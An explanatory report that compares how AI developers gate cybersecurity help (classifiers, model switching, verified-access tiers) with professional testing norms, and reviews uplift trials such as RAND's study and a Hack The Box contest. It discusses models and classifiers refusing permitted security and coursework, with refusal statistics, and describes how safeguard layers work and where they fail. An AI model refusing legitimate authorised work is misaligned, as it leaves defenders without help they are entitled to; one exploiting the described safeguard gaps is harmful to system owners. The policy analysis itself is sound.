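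OpenAI has published an example in which either the classifier or the model can stop the same request. The user asks for a proof-of-concept exploit for a known flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites, to test a fix in an authorised environment. With the ordinary version of GPT-5.5, the user may see a notice that the chat carries a possible cybersecurity risk, with a link to the verified-access programme. Alternatively, the request may reach the model, which declines to write the exploit.

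Fable 5 passes some blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. For example, if a college student asked for help finding vulnerabilities in a piece of software, Fable 5 would refuse and Opus 4.8 would respond instead, Anthropic product manager Dianne Penn told Reuters, according to teiss.

### Anthropic's written rules

Anthropic added a section on attacking computers and networks to its policy in September 2025. Anthropic (2025) explained that its models' growing ability to act as agents made large-scale abuse and malware easier. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

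Most of the policy's cyber bans depend on permission. Users may not look for vulnerabilities, break in or get past security controls without the owner's authorisation. The bans on malware and on denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working, do not include this condition. But the section ends with an exemption for research, testing and tool development on systems that the user owns or has the owner's authorisation to test. The exemption also covers work within the rules of a bug bounty or a disclosure policy, provided it is legal.

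A separate section of the policy forbids disrupting critical infrastructure, such as power grids and medical devices, and has no such exemption. The policy also forbids users from bypassing Anthropic's safeguards without its permission. Anthropic may agree on different restrictions with some government customers if it considers the remaining safeguards adequate.

A rule that depends on permission is hard to enforce one request at a time, because both the clinic's tester and a thief can claim that the clinic has agreed. Anthropic can investigate an account and suspend it later, but the classifier has to act immediately, based on little more than the conversation.

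### Four categories for Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 later in 2026, it published the four categories that its classifiers use to sort requests.

| Category | Broad examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of physical equipment, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests, red teaming, bug bounties, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block |
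| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, repairing known flaws, analysing malware, responding to an attack, security education | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic classified actions as prohibited if they help attackers far more than defenders, are openly criminal or can do severe harm. It acknowledged that defenders regularly take some of these actions. A red team, for example, may need to hide from a clinic's security software to imitate a careful intruder.

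The high-risk category covers most of a penetration tester's work. Anthropic acknowledges that the same action can be legitimate or harmful depending on who does it and who authorised it. It therefore expected to block this work on Fable 5 until it could better limit access to people it could trust.

Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find and repair vulnerabilities that many widely available models can also find, because it thinks defenders gain more than attackers from knowing about such flaws. It tries to block searches for very complex flaws that normally only top experts can identify, and it blocks the automatic writing of exploits. Because the standard for searches depends on what other models can do, Anthropic would allow more as its competitors' models improve. The standard is also difficult to apply, since nobody can be sure how hard a flaw is to find until somebody has found it.

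Anthropic set its classifiers to let a request through only if it looks very clearly safe, so they block some harmless requests in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A programmer at the clinic who asks whether a page has the letter flaw might be blocked for this reason. Anthropic's description gives no figures for either kind of error, so an outsider cannot judge how much protection the extra blocking provides.

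Anthropic also relies on access controls, safety training and monitoring after the event, and has drafted a scale for rating how serious a bypass of the safeguards is.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's verified access originally had one level. It let approved organisations use Claude Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards, as Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains. In October 2026, Anthropic replaced this level with three tiers and added its Mythos models. Its *Cyber Verification Program* gives the current terms.

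| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, red teaming, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
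| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research on the most dangerous techniques | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

The lowest tier is fairly easy to enter. An individual needs a paid account, a government photo ID and a description of their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Bug bounty hunters and volunteers who maintain open-source software can join this way, but they cannot enter a higher tier as individuals, regardless of skill.

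Anthropic asks applicants for Red Team Access to provide evidence that a testing firm's clients would recognise. An established firm can offer accreditation from CREST or CHECK, or recent credit for a vulnerability listed in the public CVE catalogue. Membership of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, also counts. A smaller firm without any of these must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and supply a recent contract, test report or client reference, with confidential details removed.

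A company's own red team has to show that the company takes security seriously, for example with an independent audit certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Finally, it must provide a redacted test report, public evidence of its work, or certificates such as the OSCP, which mainly test technical skill. Anthropic warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough.

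Red Team applicants must also attest that they carry out background checks, use devices the organisation controls, and restrict outgoing network connections. These attestations rely on the organisation's word. So does the claim that tests are approved in advance, because the listed evidence does not include the signed permission for each test.

A firm hired by the clinic needs a further approval, because by default the programme covers only independent bug bounty research and work on an organisation's own systems. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which the firm's staff use Claude and the clinic receives only finished work that they have reviewed. It also accepts applications for some defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model, but it does not yet approve products that let customers give the model their own instructions.

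Anthropic normally keeps participants' data to watch for misuse, and by default people review the warnings its automated systems raise. Some organisations that already had an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can take part without having their data kept. Anthropic can withdraw access at any time. On its developer platform, an organisation that exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users loses the relaxed access in every workspace until it is back within that limit.

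Under an earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic may reject an organisation if its main business is not cyber defence or if Anthropic cannot confirm its identity. Anthropic also considers whether someone could force the organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Members of Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners early access to Mythos, move to the top tier without a new approval for current models, so they avoid the detailed review that newcomers face.

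All three tiers prohibit the mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference. They also exclude any request where the user states a malicious purpose. This list is much shorter than Fable 5's prohibited category and omits malware and hiding from security software. Red Team Access also explicitly covers building offensive tools. Approved red teams can therefore probably get help with some work that Anthropic calls prohibited on Fable 5.

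The programme is stricter than the usage policy on denial of service. The policy's exemption for authorised testing would seem to let the clinic overload its own website to see whether it would keep working, but none of the programme's tiers allows this. Approved users may also be blocked from doing permitted work. Anthropic attributes these blocks to safeguards it is still refining.

### OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Red

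OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes the verified access programme that the company started in February 2026, alongside a model called GPT-5.3-Codex. In August, OpenAI split the programme, now part of its Daybreak product range, into two tiers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the split came days after OpenAI delayed its next major model, Astra, because of the hacking ability it showed in safety tests.

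The tiers change different parts of the system. In August, Daybreak Blue removed the screening around the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol but left the model unchanged. Daybreak Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to perform better on some offensive tasks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that the separate model was necessary because Sol still refused some work, such as testing live systems, without the screening.

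OpenAI measured the difference with a set of advanced requests, including building exploit chains and getting around login checks. With its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them. Blue access raised this only to 2.0%. The older specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

The model's own refusals were therefore enough to stop nearly all of these requests. A tester who got Blue access to write exploits would have gained almost nothing. Blue is probably more useful for everyday defence, such as analysing malware, but this test did not cover that work.

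The figures measure how often a model responded. OpenAI does not say how many requests it used, how it chose them or whether it checked that the answers were correct. A model could score 95% while writing exploits that fail. The figures also don't measure whether a model still refuses requests it should refuse, since a model that answered everyone would score 100%.

Other results in the same announcement show that a model that responds more often doesn't always do better work. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on one test of turning known flaws into working exploits, but Sol did best on a harder test under the standard limit on turns. GPT-5.6-Cyber also scored lower on a third test, which OpenAI attributes to shorter and less detailed vulnerability reports.

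OpenAI also published an example request for a tool that bypasses the prompts protecting saved passwords on a Mac. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and both versions of Sol refused. The request contains no information about ownership, permission or scope, so the case for answering it depends almost entirely on OpenAI having already approved the user.

### Who can use Daybreak now

OpenAI has since become stricter about who gets Red access. In August it offered both tiers to approved individuals and organisations. By late 2026, it accepted Red applications only from organisations, though some individuals have access as an exception. Individuals aged 18 or over can still apply for Blue.

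OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use, risk and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Unlike Anthropic, it does not list on its help page any certificates or accreditations that would satisfy its reviewers. Since September it has required individual users to have hardware security keys, small devices that make a stolen password much less useful. OpenAI admits in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

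Blue now reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier general models, and on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 models, Blue users get relaxed safeguards only if their organisation also has Red approval, and the relaxed setting is off by default. On GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, only Red relaxes the standard safeguards.

OpenAI bases the restrictions on how dangerous it judges the models to be. GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. At that level, a model with suitable tools can find unknown vulnerabilities and exploit them in several well-protected systems without a person directing each step, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

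GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November 2026, is also rated Critical. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to stay within the scope researchers set. All Red customers are eligible for GPT-5.6-Cyber, but they need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that OpenAI initially gave the model to a selected group and by default accepts programming requests to it only from approved networks. OpenAI planned to extend it to the other Red customers within weeks.

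All Daybreak users must accept the Cyber Abuse Policy, which forbids using OpenAI's services to help compromise an information system's integrity, confidentiality or availability. It treats dual-use work as abuse if the user has malicious intent, lacks proper authorisation or goes beyond what was authorised. A longer version of the policy lists prohibited activities, including password theft, malware and denial of service, and forbids helping sanctioned organisations or known malicious actors. It exempts defensive, educational and authorised work that does not enable real-world harm.

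A tester may therefore use Daybreak on the clinic's website only with explicit permission, and may not share their access with the clinic. OpenAI runs a separate partner programme for security firms that want to build its models into their work for customers. It lists penetration testing, red teaming and incident response among the services these partners can offer.

### Google, Meta and Moonshot

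Google relies more on choosing partners than on publishing entry requirements. Its Fairwind Program gives governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies early access to advanced models so they can improve their defences before new threats arrive (Google DeepMind, *Fairwind Program*). Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* also describes a trusted group of cloud customers and security companies.

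In July 2026 Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model that finds flaws, checks whether someone could exploit them and writes repairs. Paganini (2026), in *Google Released Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber AI*, reports that Google reserved the model for governments and trusted partners because of its dual-use nature. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) reports that Google published no selection criteria. An organisation that Google leaves out therefore cannot tell what it would need to change. In September Google also gave vetted defenders the first access to Gemini 4 Argon, according to Riley. Early access resembles coordinated disclosure because it gives defenders time to prepare before everyone else catches up.

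Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4, its open-weight models from 2025, forbids users from creating malicious code or interfering with the working of a computer system. Meta can do little to enforce this rule when the models run on computers it does not control, because it cannot see the requests or the answers. The policy does not cover Meta's newer Muse models.

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot tried to limit what the model could do by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test. Moonshot made the model's files public in November.

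This restriction remains in place when someone downloads the model, unlike a classifier that runs on the developer's computers. But it probably cannot remove the skill altogether, because much of a model's hacking ability presumably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot would want to keep. It also limits the clinic's tester as much as a thief, and Moonshot can restore the missing knowledge for approved users only by training the model further or offering them a different one.

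| Developer | Users without approval | Vetted users | Who can qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with routine defence, while Fable 5's classifiers block most offensive work | Three tiers, up to tests of critical infrastructure | Individuals for Defense Access, organisations for all tiers |
| OpenAI | Standard safeguards, and no specialised cyber models | Blue relaxes some general models, while Red also offers cyber models | Individuals for Blue, organisations for both tiers |
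| Google | No access to Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Early or exclusive access to some models | Governments and partners that Google selects |
| Meta, for Llama 4 | A written ban that Meta can rarely enforce on downloaded copies | No separate tier | Not applicable |
| Moonshot, for Kimi K3.1 Pro | A model trained without cyberattack material | No separate tier | Not applicable |

Under these rules, a freelance penetration tester with years of experience can join only the lower tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI, which accept individuals but are not meant for writing exploits. Yet anyone, including a criminal, can download Kimi K3.1 Pro without showing a certificate.

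## Where do model policies match professional norms, and where do they differ?

AI developers have adopted the security profession's central rule, that the owner of a system decides who may attack it. Because developers usually can't see the owner's permission or the system, they find the rule harder to apply than testing firms do. The table compares the profession's norms with the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, chosen as examples because both have published detailed access rules.

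| Setting | What people may learn or do | Who may take part | Against which targets | What happens to the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courses | Real attacks, often with lessons in law and ethics | Enrolled students at universities, or anyone who pays for a commercial course | Laboratory machines | They usually stay in the class |
| Competitions | Any technique the contest rules allow | Almost anyone who registers | Systems built for the contest | Players publish solutions afterwards |
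| Penetration tests | Real attacks within the scope | Testers the client has chosen, often with certificates | Live systems, with the owner's written permission | A private report to the client |
| Coordinated disclosure | A description of the flaw, often with a proof of concept | The maker first, then everyone | The finder's own copy, or systems that a disclosure policy covers | Publication after a fix or a deadline |
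| Model policies | Explanation and routine defence, with more offensive work after approval | Everyone for the basics, then users whose identity and work the developer has checked | Systems the user owns or may test, usually on the user's word | Few rules for users, though the developer may keep the conversation |

Each of the older norms strictly regulates something its organisers control. A university controls its laboratory, contest organisers build the targets, and a client signs a contract with the testers. An AI developer controls the model and the accounts, so its rules focus on what the model will do and who is asking.

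### What the rules have in common

OpenAI follows the profession's rules in its own security work. It tells outsiders who want to test its services how to request authorisation and which kinds of test are in scope. When it finds flaws in other makers' products, its reports include a proof of concept where possible. A security engineer reviews reports of flaws found by automated systems before OpenAI sends them. This review should spare makers some of the false reports that have burdened projects like cURL.

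Like a testing firm's clients, Anthropic treats certificates as a sign of skill that an outsider can check. It prefers links to a public registry or the issuer's page, and the name on the evidence must match the applicant's. A certificate is weak evidence of honesty, which is presumably why applicants for Red Team Access must also attest to background checks.

Both the profession and the developers treat common knowledge as harmless. Anthropic counts certification courses, questions about historical vulnerabilities and practices from textbooks as benign uses of Claude Fable 5. Defenders of hacking courses similarly argue that withholding material protects nobody if a would-be criminal can read it for free.

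Anthropic's rule on malware resembles the antivirus industry's proposal to the University of Calgary in that Fable 5's classifiers are meant to let people analyze malware but not write it. But Anthropic warned in October 2026 that classifiers on its general models might also interrupt malware analysis, so the line is less clear in practice.

### Permission on the user's word

A penetration tester's scope lists systems, methods and dates, but a developer's approval can be much less specific. In September 2026, before Anthropic introduced its current tiers, the software company Fintable (2026) posted its approval letter from the verification programme. Anthropic had relaxed its safeguards only for the uses described in the application, and could withdraw approval if the activity went beyond them. These limits resemble a scope, but an applicant can describe a kind of work without listing the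 systems involved. If a user approved for penetration testing attacks a clinic's website, a classifier can't determine from the approval whether the clinic has agreed.

Anthropic already accepts a redacted contract as proof that a small testing firm does real work, so it could also ask to see the signed permission for each test. It would then have to check that the signature was genuine and that the signer had authority over the system. In the Iowa courthouse case, even telephone calls to the client's staff did not settle the question of authority. A developer with many customers could not investigate every test this closely, so relying on the user's word is reasonable for routine work.

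The cost argument is weaker for the few organisations that test power grids or payment systems. Anthropic asks more of them by requiring applicants for Specialized Access to show that they have authority to test such systems.

Developers also require users to protect their accounts, which matters much less in a course or a contest. Anthropic requires approved organisations to replace their API keys, which let software use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer accept long-lived keys. OpenAI can withdraw an individual's approval if the user turns off the required account security. These conditions exist because anyone who takes over an approved account can use everything the developer has unlocked for it, whereas stealing a tester's certificate does not give the thief the tester's skill.

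### Exercises that courses set and classifiers block

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on the company's general models "block most cyber work". Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that when a user asks Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 to write an exploit or carry out a penetration test, the request may go to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead. Users can still ask the stronger models to scan source code for flaws and sort vulnerability reports.

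The restricted tasks are ordinary exercises in a hacking course. Fable 5's benign category includes education, but Anthropic does not say how its classifiers should treat an educational exercise in writing an exploit.

The classifiers also check the files, search results and other material that the model reads, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, van de Meer (2026) describes losing access to Opus 5.5 during a programming session, then applying for verification and getting it the same day. One blogger's experience does not show how often this happens, but a student who uploads lecture notes about attacks could plausibly have the same problem.

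Some of this strictness is justified. Whatever Calgary's students made stayed in the laboratory, whereas a model's answer goes to a computer the developer may not control. A teacher can also get to know a class of sixteen, while a public model answers anyone with an account.

An exercise on an old, well-documented flaw gives a criminal little that a free collection like Metasploit doesn't already provide. Anthropic already applies this reasoning to finding flaws, but it publishes no similar exception for writing exploits, even when a working exploit has been public for years. This looks like caution about what the classifiers can reliably distinguish, and better classifiers might make it unnecessary. When OpenAI introduced verified access, it likewise warned that its safeguards might affect security professionals while it was still adjusting those safeguards.

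### Individuals and organisations

OpenAI rewards good-faith hackers who report flaws in its systems, but it does not accept applications from individuals for Daybreak Red. Anthropic similarly invites researchers to report ways around Fable 5's safeguards but keeps individuals out of Red Team Access.

An open bug bounty is compatible with a stricter policy on model access. A company that opens its website to strangers exposes one target, whereas a developer that gives them a model capable of advanced attacks provides a tool they can use against other people's systems. That difference is a good reason to set a higher standard for access to the model.

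Making that standard depend on whether the applicant is an organisation is harder to justify. An organisation has a registration number, a reputation to protect and managers who can discipline staff. But a testing firm can meet Anthropic's evidence requirement with one recent credit for a vulnerability in the CVE catalogue, and the published list sets no minimum size for the firm. A freelance researcher with a dozen credits cannot apply, though the same person apparently could after forming a company that met the security conditions.

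Employment is also a weak guarantee of honesty, as the ransomware negotiators at DigitalMint showed. For now, the limits on individuals are largely a convenience for the developers. Anthropic and OpenAI both say their limits apply "at this time", which suggests that they may accept more individuals once they can vet them better.

Rejected applicants can also find it hard to learn what went wrong. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, an Anthropic help page from July 2026, said the company expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and offered an appeal form. Anthropic's current terms let applicants try again after seven days. Keeping the checks secret makes them harder to cheat, but it also keeps honest applicants from knowing which document to correct.

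### A record of every request

A teacher can watch students in a laboratory but can't supervise them after they graduate, and a university can't take back the skills it taught them. By contrast, Anthropic runs automated checks on every request to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and can suspend an account if it suspects misuse.

This power to correct mistakes should let developers admit users more freely. For advanced offensive work, they have instead combined monitoring with strict entry requirements. Doing both makes sense because suspending an account does not remove an exploit that the user has already copied. The records, like the network logs from the United Arab Emirates, also provide little evidence of motive, and unless the model runs the tools itself, the developer may not see what the user does with an answer.

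Data retention can conflict with a tester's duty to protect the client's data, because Anthropic exempts only internal use. A firm that shows Claude the clinic's patient register would be passing those records to another company, which might store them. A careful firm would get the clinic's agreement first, but Anthropic's list of what to prepare for client work does not include such an agreement.

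### Four people and one patched flaw

Suppose that in 2025 the maker of the clinic's appointment software announced a flaw and released a fix. The description and a proof of concept are public. A student, a CTF player, an independent bug hunter and a testing firm each ask an AI model to help confirm the flaw on a particular system. The help they can expect depends on what they mean by "confirm".

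| Request | Anthropic's published rules | OpenAI's published rules |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the public description | Open to everyone | Probably open to everyone, since the abuse policy exempts educational work |
| Check whether source code contains the fix | Open to everyone | Open to everyone, as secure code review |
| Reproduce the flaw with the public proof of concept | Classifiers may interrupt, but Defense Access covers "validation" | Safeguards may block it, but Daybreak Blue covers "patch validation" |
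| Write a new exploit | Red Team Access | Daybreak Red |

Neither company says exactly where validation ends and exploit development begins. Validating a report often means replicating the flaw, which usually takes some form of exploit. If the public proof of concept does not work on the version in question, somebody has to adapt it, and the user cannot tell from the rules whether this requires the higher tier. Even after approval, OpenAI may block a request it considers too ambiguous.

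Some caution about patched flaws is justified. Many organisations are slow to install fixes, and Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* warns that exploits are appearing sooner after fixes. This supports restricting help in the weeks after a fix comes out. For a flaw from 2025 with public exploit code, the main remaining risk is that the model helps a novice who has the code but cannot make it work.

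The student wants to reproduce the flaw on an old copy of the software in a university laboratory. Many courses would set this as an exercise, and the university's permission satisfies both developers' rules on authorisation. But neither developer's programme page mentions students. A student could apply individually for Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, though it is unclear whether coursework counts as security work. OpenAI's age limit would exclude some first-year students, and individuals also need a paid plan.

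Anthropic lets universities apply as organisations but doesn't say whether a class may use the access. Under Red Team Access, a university could add only people on the team named in its application. It would also have to attest to background checks that the NSA does not require of the courses it endorses. Anthropic and OpenAI probably designed these programmes for working professionals and gave little thought to students.

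The CTF player has found the old software on a contest machine. The organisers permit the attack, nobody's data is at risk, and the player can usually publish the solution afterwards. Whether the player may use AI depends on the contest's rules, and LakeCTF would forbid even asking a model for an explanation. Anthropic's usage policy allows the work because the system's owner has authorised it. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's access rules mention competitions, and OpenAI reserves Daybreak for "authorized defensive cybersecurity work", which may not include them.

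The player's best argument is that the target is harmless, but a developer usually can't confirm this from the conversation, so treating the contest machine like a live website is a reasonable default. Organisers could remove much of the uncertainty by registering their systems with a developer in advance, but neither company's access page offers this.

The bug hunter suspects that a company with a public bounty has not installed the fix. If the bounty's rules cover the system, the hunter may test it and should stop after showing that the flaw exists. Anthropic says its usage policy allows authorised bug bounties, but Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block bug bounty work. Defense Access resolves part of this conflict, because it is open to bug bounty hunters and covers validation. It does not cover penetration testing or exploit development, so the hunter might get help confirming the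 flaw but not showing what an intruder could do next.

OpenAI's Daybreak Blue would help the hunter with some general models, but GPT-6.2 Astra would keep its standard safeguards. OpenAI requires explicit authorisation but does not say whether a public bounty page is enough. It probably is, since the page exists to give permission.

The testing firm has the clinic's signed permission, and the profession expects it to confirm a flaw by exploiting it. To validate flaws and do nothing more, the firm could apply to Anthropic for Defense Access, but a full penetration test would need Red Team Access. Either way, it needs separate approval for client work, which covers only systems that the client owns or operates. The clinic's staff might need the exploit to check the repair, but Anthropic does not say whether the firm's report may include one that Claude wrote.

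OpenAI includes penetration testing in Daybreak Red. Its help page allows work on other people's systems with explicit authorisation, but also says that Daybreak may not be used for customers. The ban seems aimed at firms that would pass their access on to customers. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* does little to clarify this, because it directs most organisations to start with Blue for internal defensive work. A penetration testing firm would be wise to get OpenAI's answer in writing before it starts testing the clinic's systems.

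## How much do AI assistants help people carry out attacks?

Anthropic and OpenAI limit help with writing exploits to vetted organisations because they expect it to make some users more dangerous. Researchers can test this by giving an AI model to some people and not to others, then comparing how far each group gets with an attack. The strongest trial so far found that 2025 chatbots did not clearly raise the share of people who finished an attack, although beginners seemed to find it easier to get started.

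### How researchers measure uplift

Suppose researchers build a copy of the clinic's website and ask volunteers to reach the invented patient register. In a *randomised controlled trial*, the researchers randomly assign each volunteer either to use the AI or to join the *control group*, which works without it. This makes the two groups similar on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a difference in results too large to be luck probably comes from the AI. If volunteers instead chose whether to use the AI, those who did might do better because they were keener or more skilled to begin with.

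Researchers often divide participants into skill tiers, since an average over everyone can hide a large benefit to beginners. They also have to choose whether to measure completion (the share of people who reach the end of the attack chain), progress (how many steps they manage) or speed (how long they take). A beginner who gets into a staff account but never opens the register has made progress but hasn't completed the attack.

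The word "uplift" can mislead because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label. AI can also waste people's time. Macaulay and colleagues describe a contest puzzle about shipping in which an assistant confidently gave the wrong route for a vessel because it relied on general knowledge of the sea instead of the data supplied.

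Running such a trial is harder with AI than with a drug. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had worked on uplift studies in several fields. One said that a control group with internet access can easily cheat by opening a chatbot, whereas patients in a drug trial can rarely get the drug. Another, who was working on a cybersecurity study, noticed that the same model refused more requests after an update. If that happens partway through a trial, early and late participants will have used different tools.

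People also get better at using AI. An interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift for someone who had never used AI, but possibly much more for the same person six months later. Criminals, the people researchers most want to study, don't sign up for trials, so researchers have to study students and professionals instead.

Two early experiments are now mainly of historical interest. In one, the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, gave four people online hacking games to solve in June 2023 with help from either ChatGPT or a search engine. Three of them had never written code. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* reports that ChatGPT helped novices produce working code faster, but that novices were poorly equipped to notice when its answers were false. With only four participants, the experiment can suggest what to look for but can't show how large an effect is.

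A year later, Meta ran a bigger study, described in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), with 62 employees. Half were offensive security experts and half were technical staff without that background. They attempted one hacking challenge with only internet access, then a different one of similar difficulty with Meta's Llama 3 405B model as well. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports insignificant uplift for both groups. But everyone had the model in the second round, so its effect can't be separated from the effects of practice or tiredness from the first. Meta also had a stake in the result because it was testing its own product.

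### RAND's trial for the UK government

RAND, a US research institute, ran a much stronger test for the UK AI Security Institute, which wanted to know how AI affects attackers below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 people who took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Only half had access to AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

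*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which participants had eight hours to attempt three attack chains of differing difficulty, using AI models as chatbots. The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

| Outcome | Novices | Technical participants |
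|---|---|---|
| Completing the easiest chain | 18 percentage points higher with AI | 5 percentage points higher with AI |
| Completing the harder chains | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI |
| Time taken by those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster with AI | 1.4 times faster with AI |

The completion gains were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the gains in speed.

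AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. It seems to have given people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both, rather than making every step easier. People who would have given up early kept going. RAND therefore advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers and to keep installing fixes.

Even apart from their lack of statistical significance, the speed figures are weaker evidence than they look because they compare only the people who finished, and random assignment doesn't make those subgroups alike. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, they were probably slow and would lower the AI group's average speed, while similar novices in the control group would not finish and so would not be counted. This effect could make the true speedup larger than 2.2 times, though there could also be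 no speedup at all.

Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal. Of those, 40% needed three or more follow-ups, so about one in five people with AI lost time this way. The trial therefore measured models with their safeguards on. An equally capable model that never refused might have helped more, but RAND could not measure how much the refusals held people back because the trial had only two groups, one with AI and one without.

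### What an insignificant result shows

When a result is statistically insignificant, chance alone could plausibly have produced a gap that large, but the AI may still have made a difference.

Suppose, for example, that 40 novices work without AI and eight of them finish, while another 40 work with AI and 15 finish. The gap is 17.5 percentage points, close to RAND's figure for novices. By a standard calculation, the real effect of AI could plausibly be anywhere from a drop of about two points to a gain of 37, which would nearly triple the number of novices who finish. Halving the width of that range would take about four times as many people, or roughly 320. Trials are rarely that large; the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants.

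The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it compares two uncertain figures. Aguirre and colleagues describe it as limited evidence and suggest it may reflect the "skill-levelling" found in other studies. Technical participants may also have had less room to improve on the easiest chain.

Almost nobody in either group finished the harder chains, so the completion rates would hardly differ even if AI had taken people most of the way. The results still show that a person of modest skill with a 2025 chatbot and a working day was very unlikely to complete a difficult attack. This is more useful than the uplift estimate for judging how dangerous the chatbots were, because it concerns what people could actually do.

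Researchers also have to choose a few routes of attack to test, and one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on others. RAND's challenges tested technical intrusion, so the results provide little evidence about whether AI helps a criminal write a convincing email to the clinic's receptionist.

The finding also became outdated quickly, because Sperisen and colleagues later had an AI agent solve all the same challenges in under an hour each.

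### Hack The Box's contest

A much larger comparison appears to show much larger gains. In November 2025, Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, ran a three-day online CTF with separate entries for human-only teams and for teams using AI agents under human oversight. The company's analysis covers the 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-assisted teams that attempted at least one of the 36 puzzles. *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, its briefing for heads of security, reports that 87 of the AI-assisted teams (about 73%) solved at least one puzzle, compared with 441 of the human-only teams (46%).

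The headline figure is that AI-assisted teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of human-only teams. Among teams that solved at least one puzzle, though, the rates were 27% and 16%, a ratio of 1.7. Part of the difference probably comes from how the company calculates the larger figure. It works out a ratio for each puzzle and then averages the ratios, so a few puzzles that hardly anyone solves can raise the average a great deal. Suppose 60% of AI-assisted teams and 40% of human-only teams solve one puzzle, while 5% and 1% solve another. The ratios are 1.5 and 5, which average 3.25, but the AI-assisted teams have solved only about 1.6 times as many puzzles per team.

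The teams were not randomly assigned, although Hack The Box calls this a controlled comparison. Teams that chose to enter with an AI agent in 2025 may have built agents for a living and may have been stronger than the average human-only team even without the agent, which would exaggerate the benefit of AI. Some supposedly human-only teams may also have secretly used AI, which would hide some of the benefit. Either effect could be large.

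The company also has an interest in the answer, because it trains both people and AI agents, and its briefing recommends investing in training and in keeping expert staff. This is a reason to look closely at how the briefing interprets the scores, though not to think the scores themselves are wrong.

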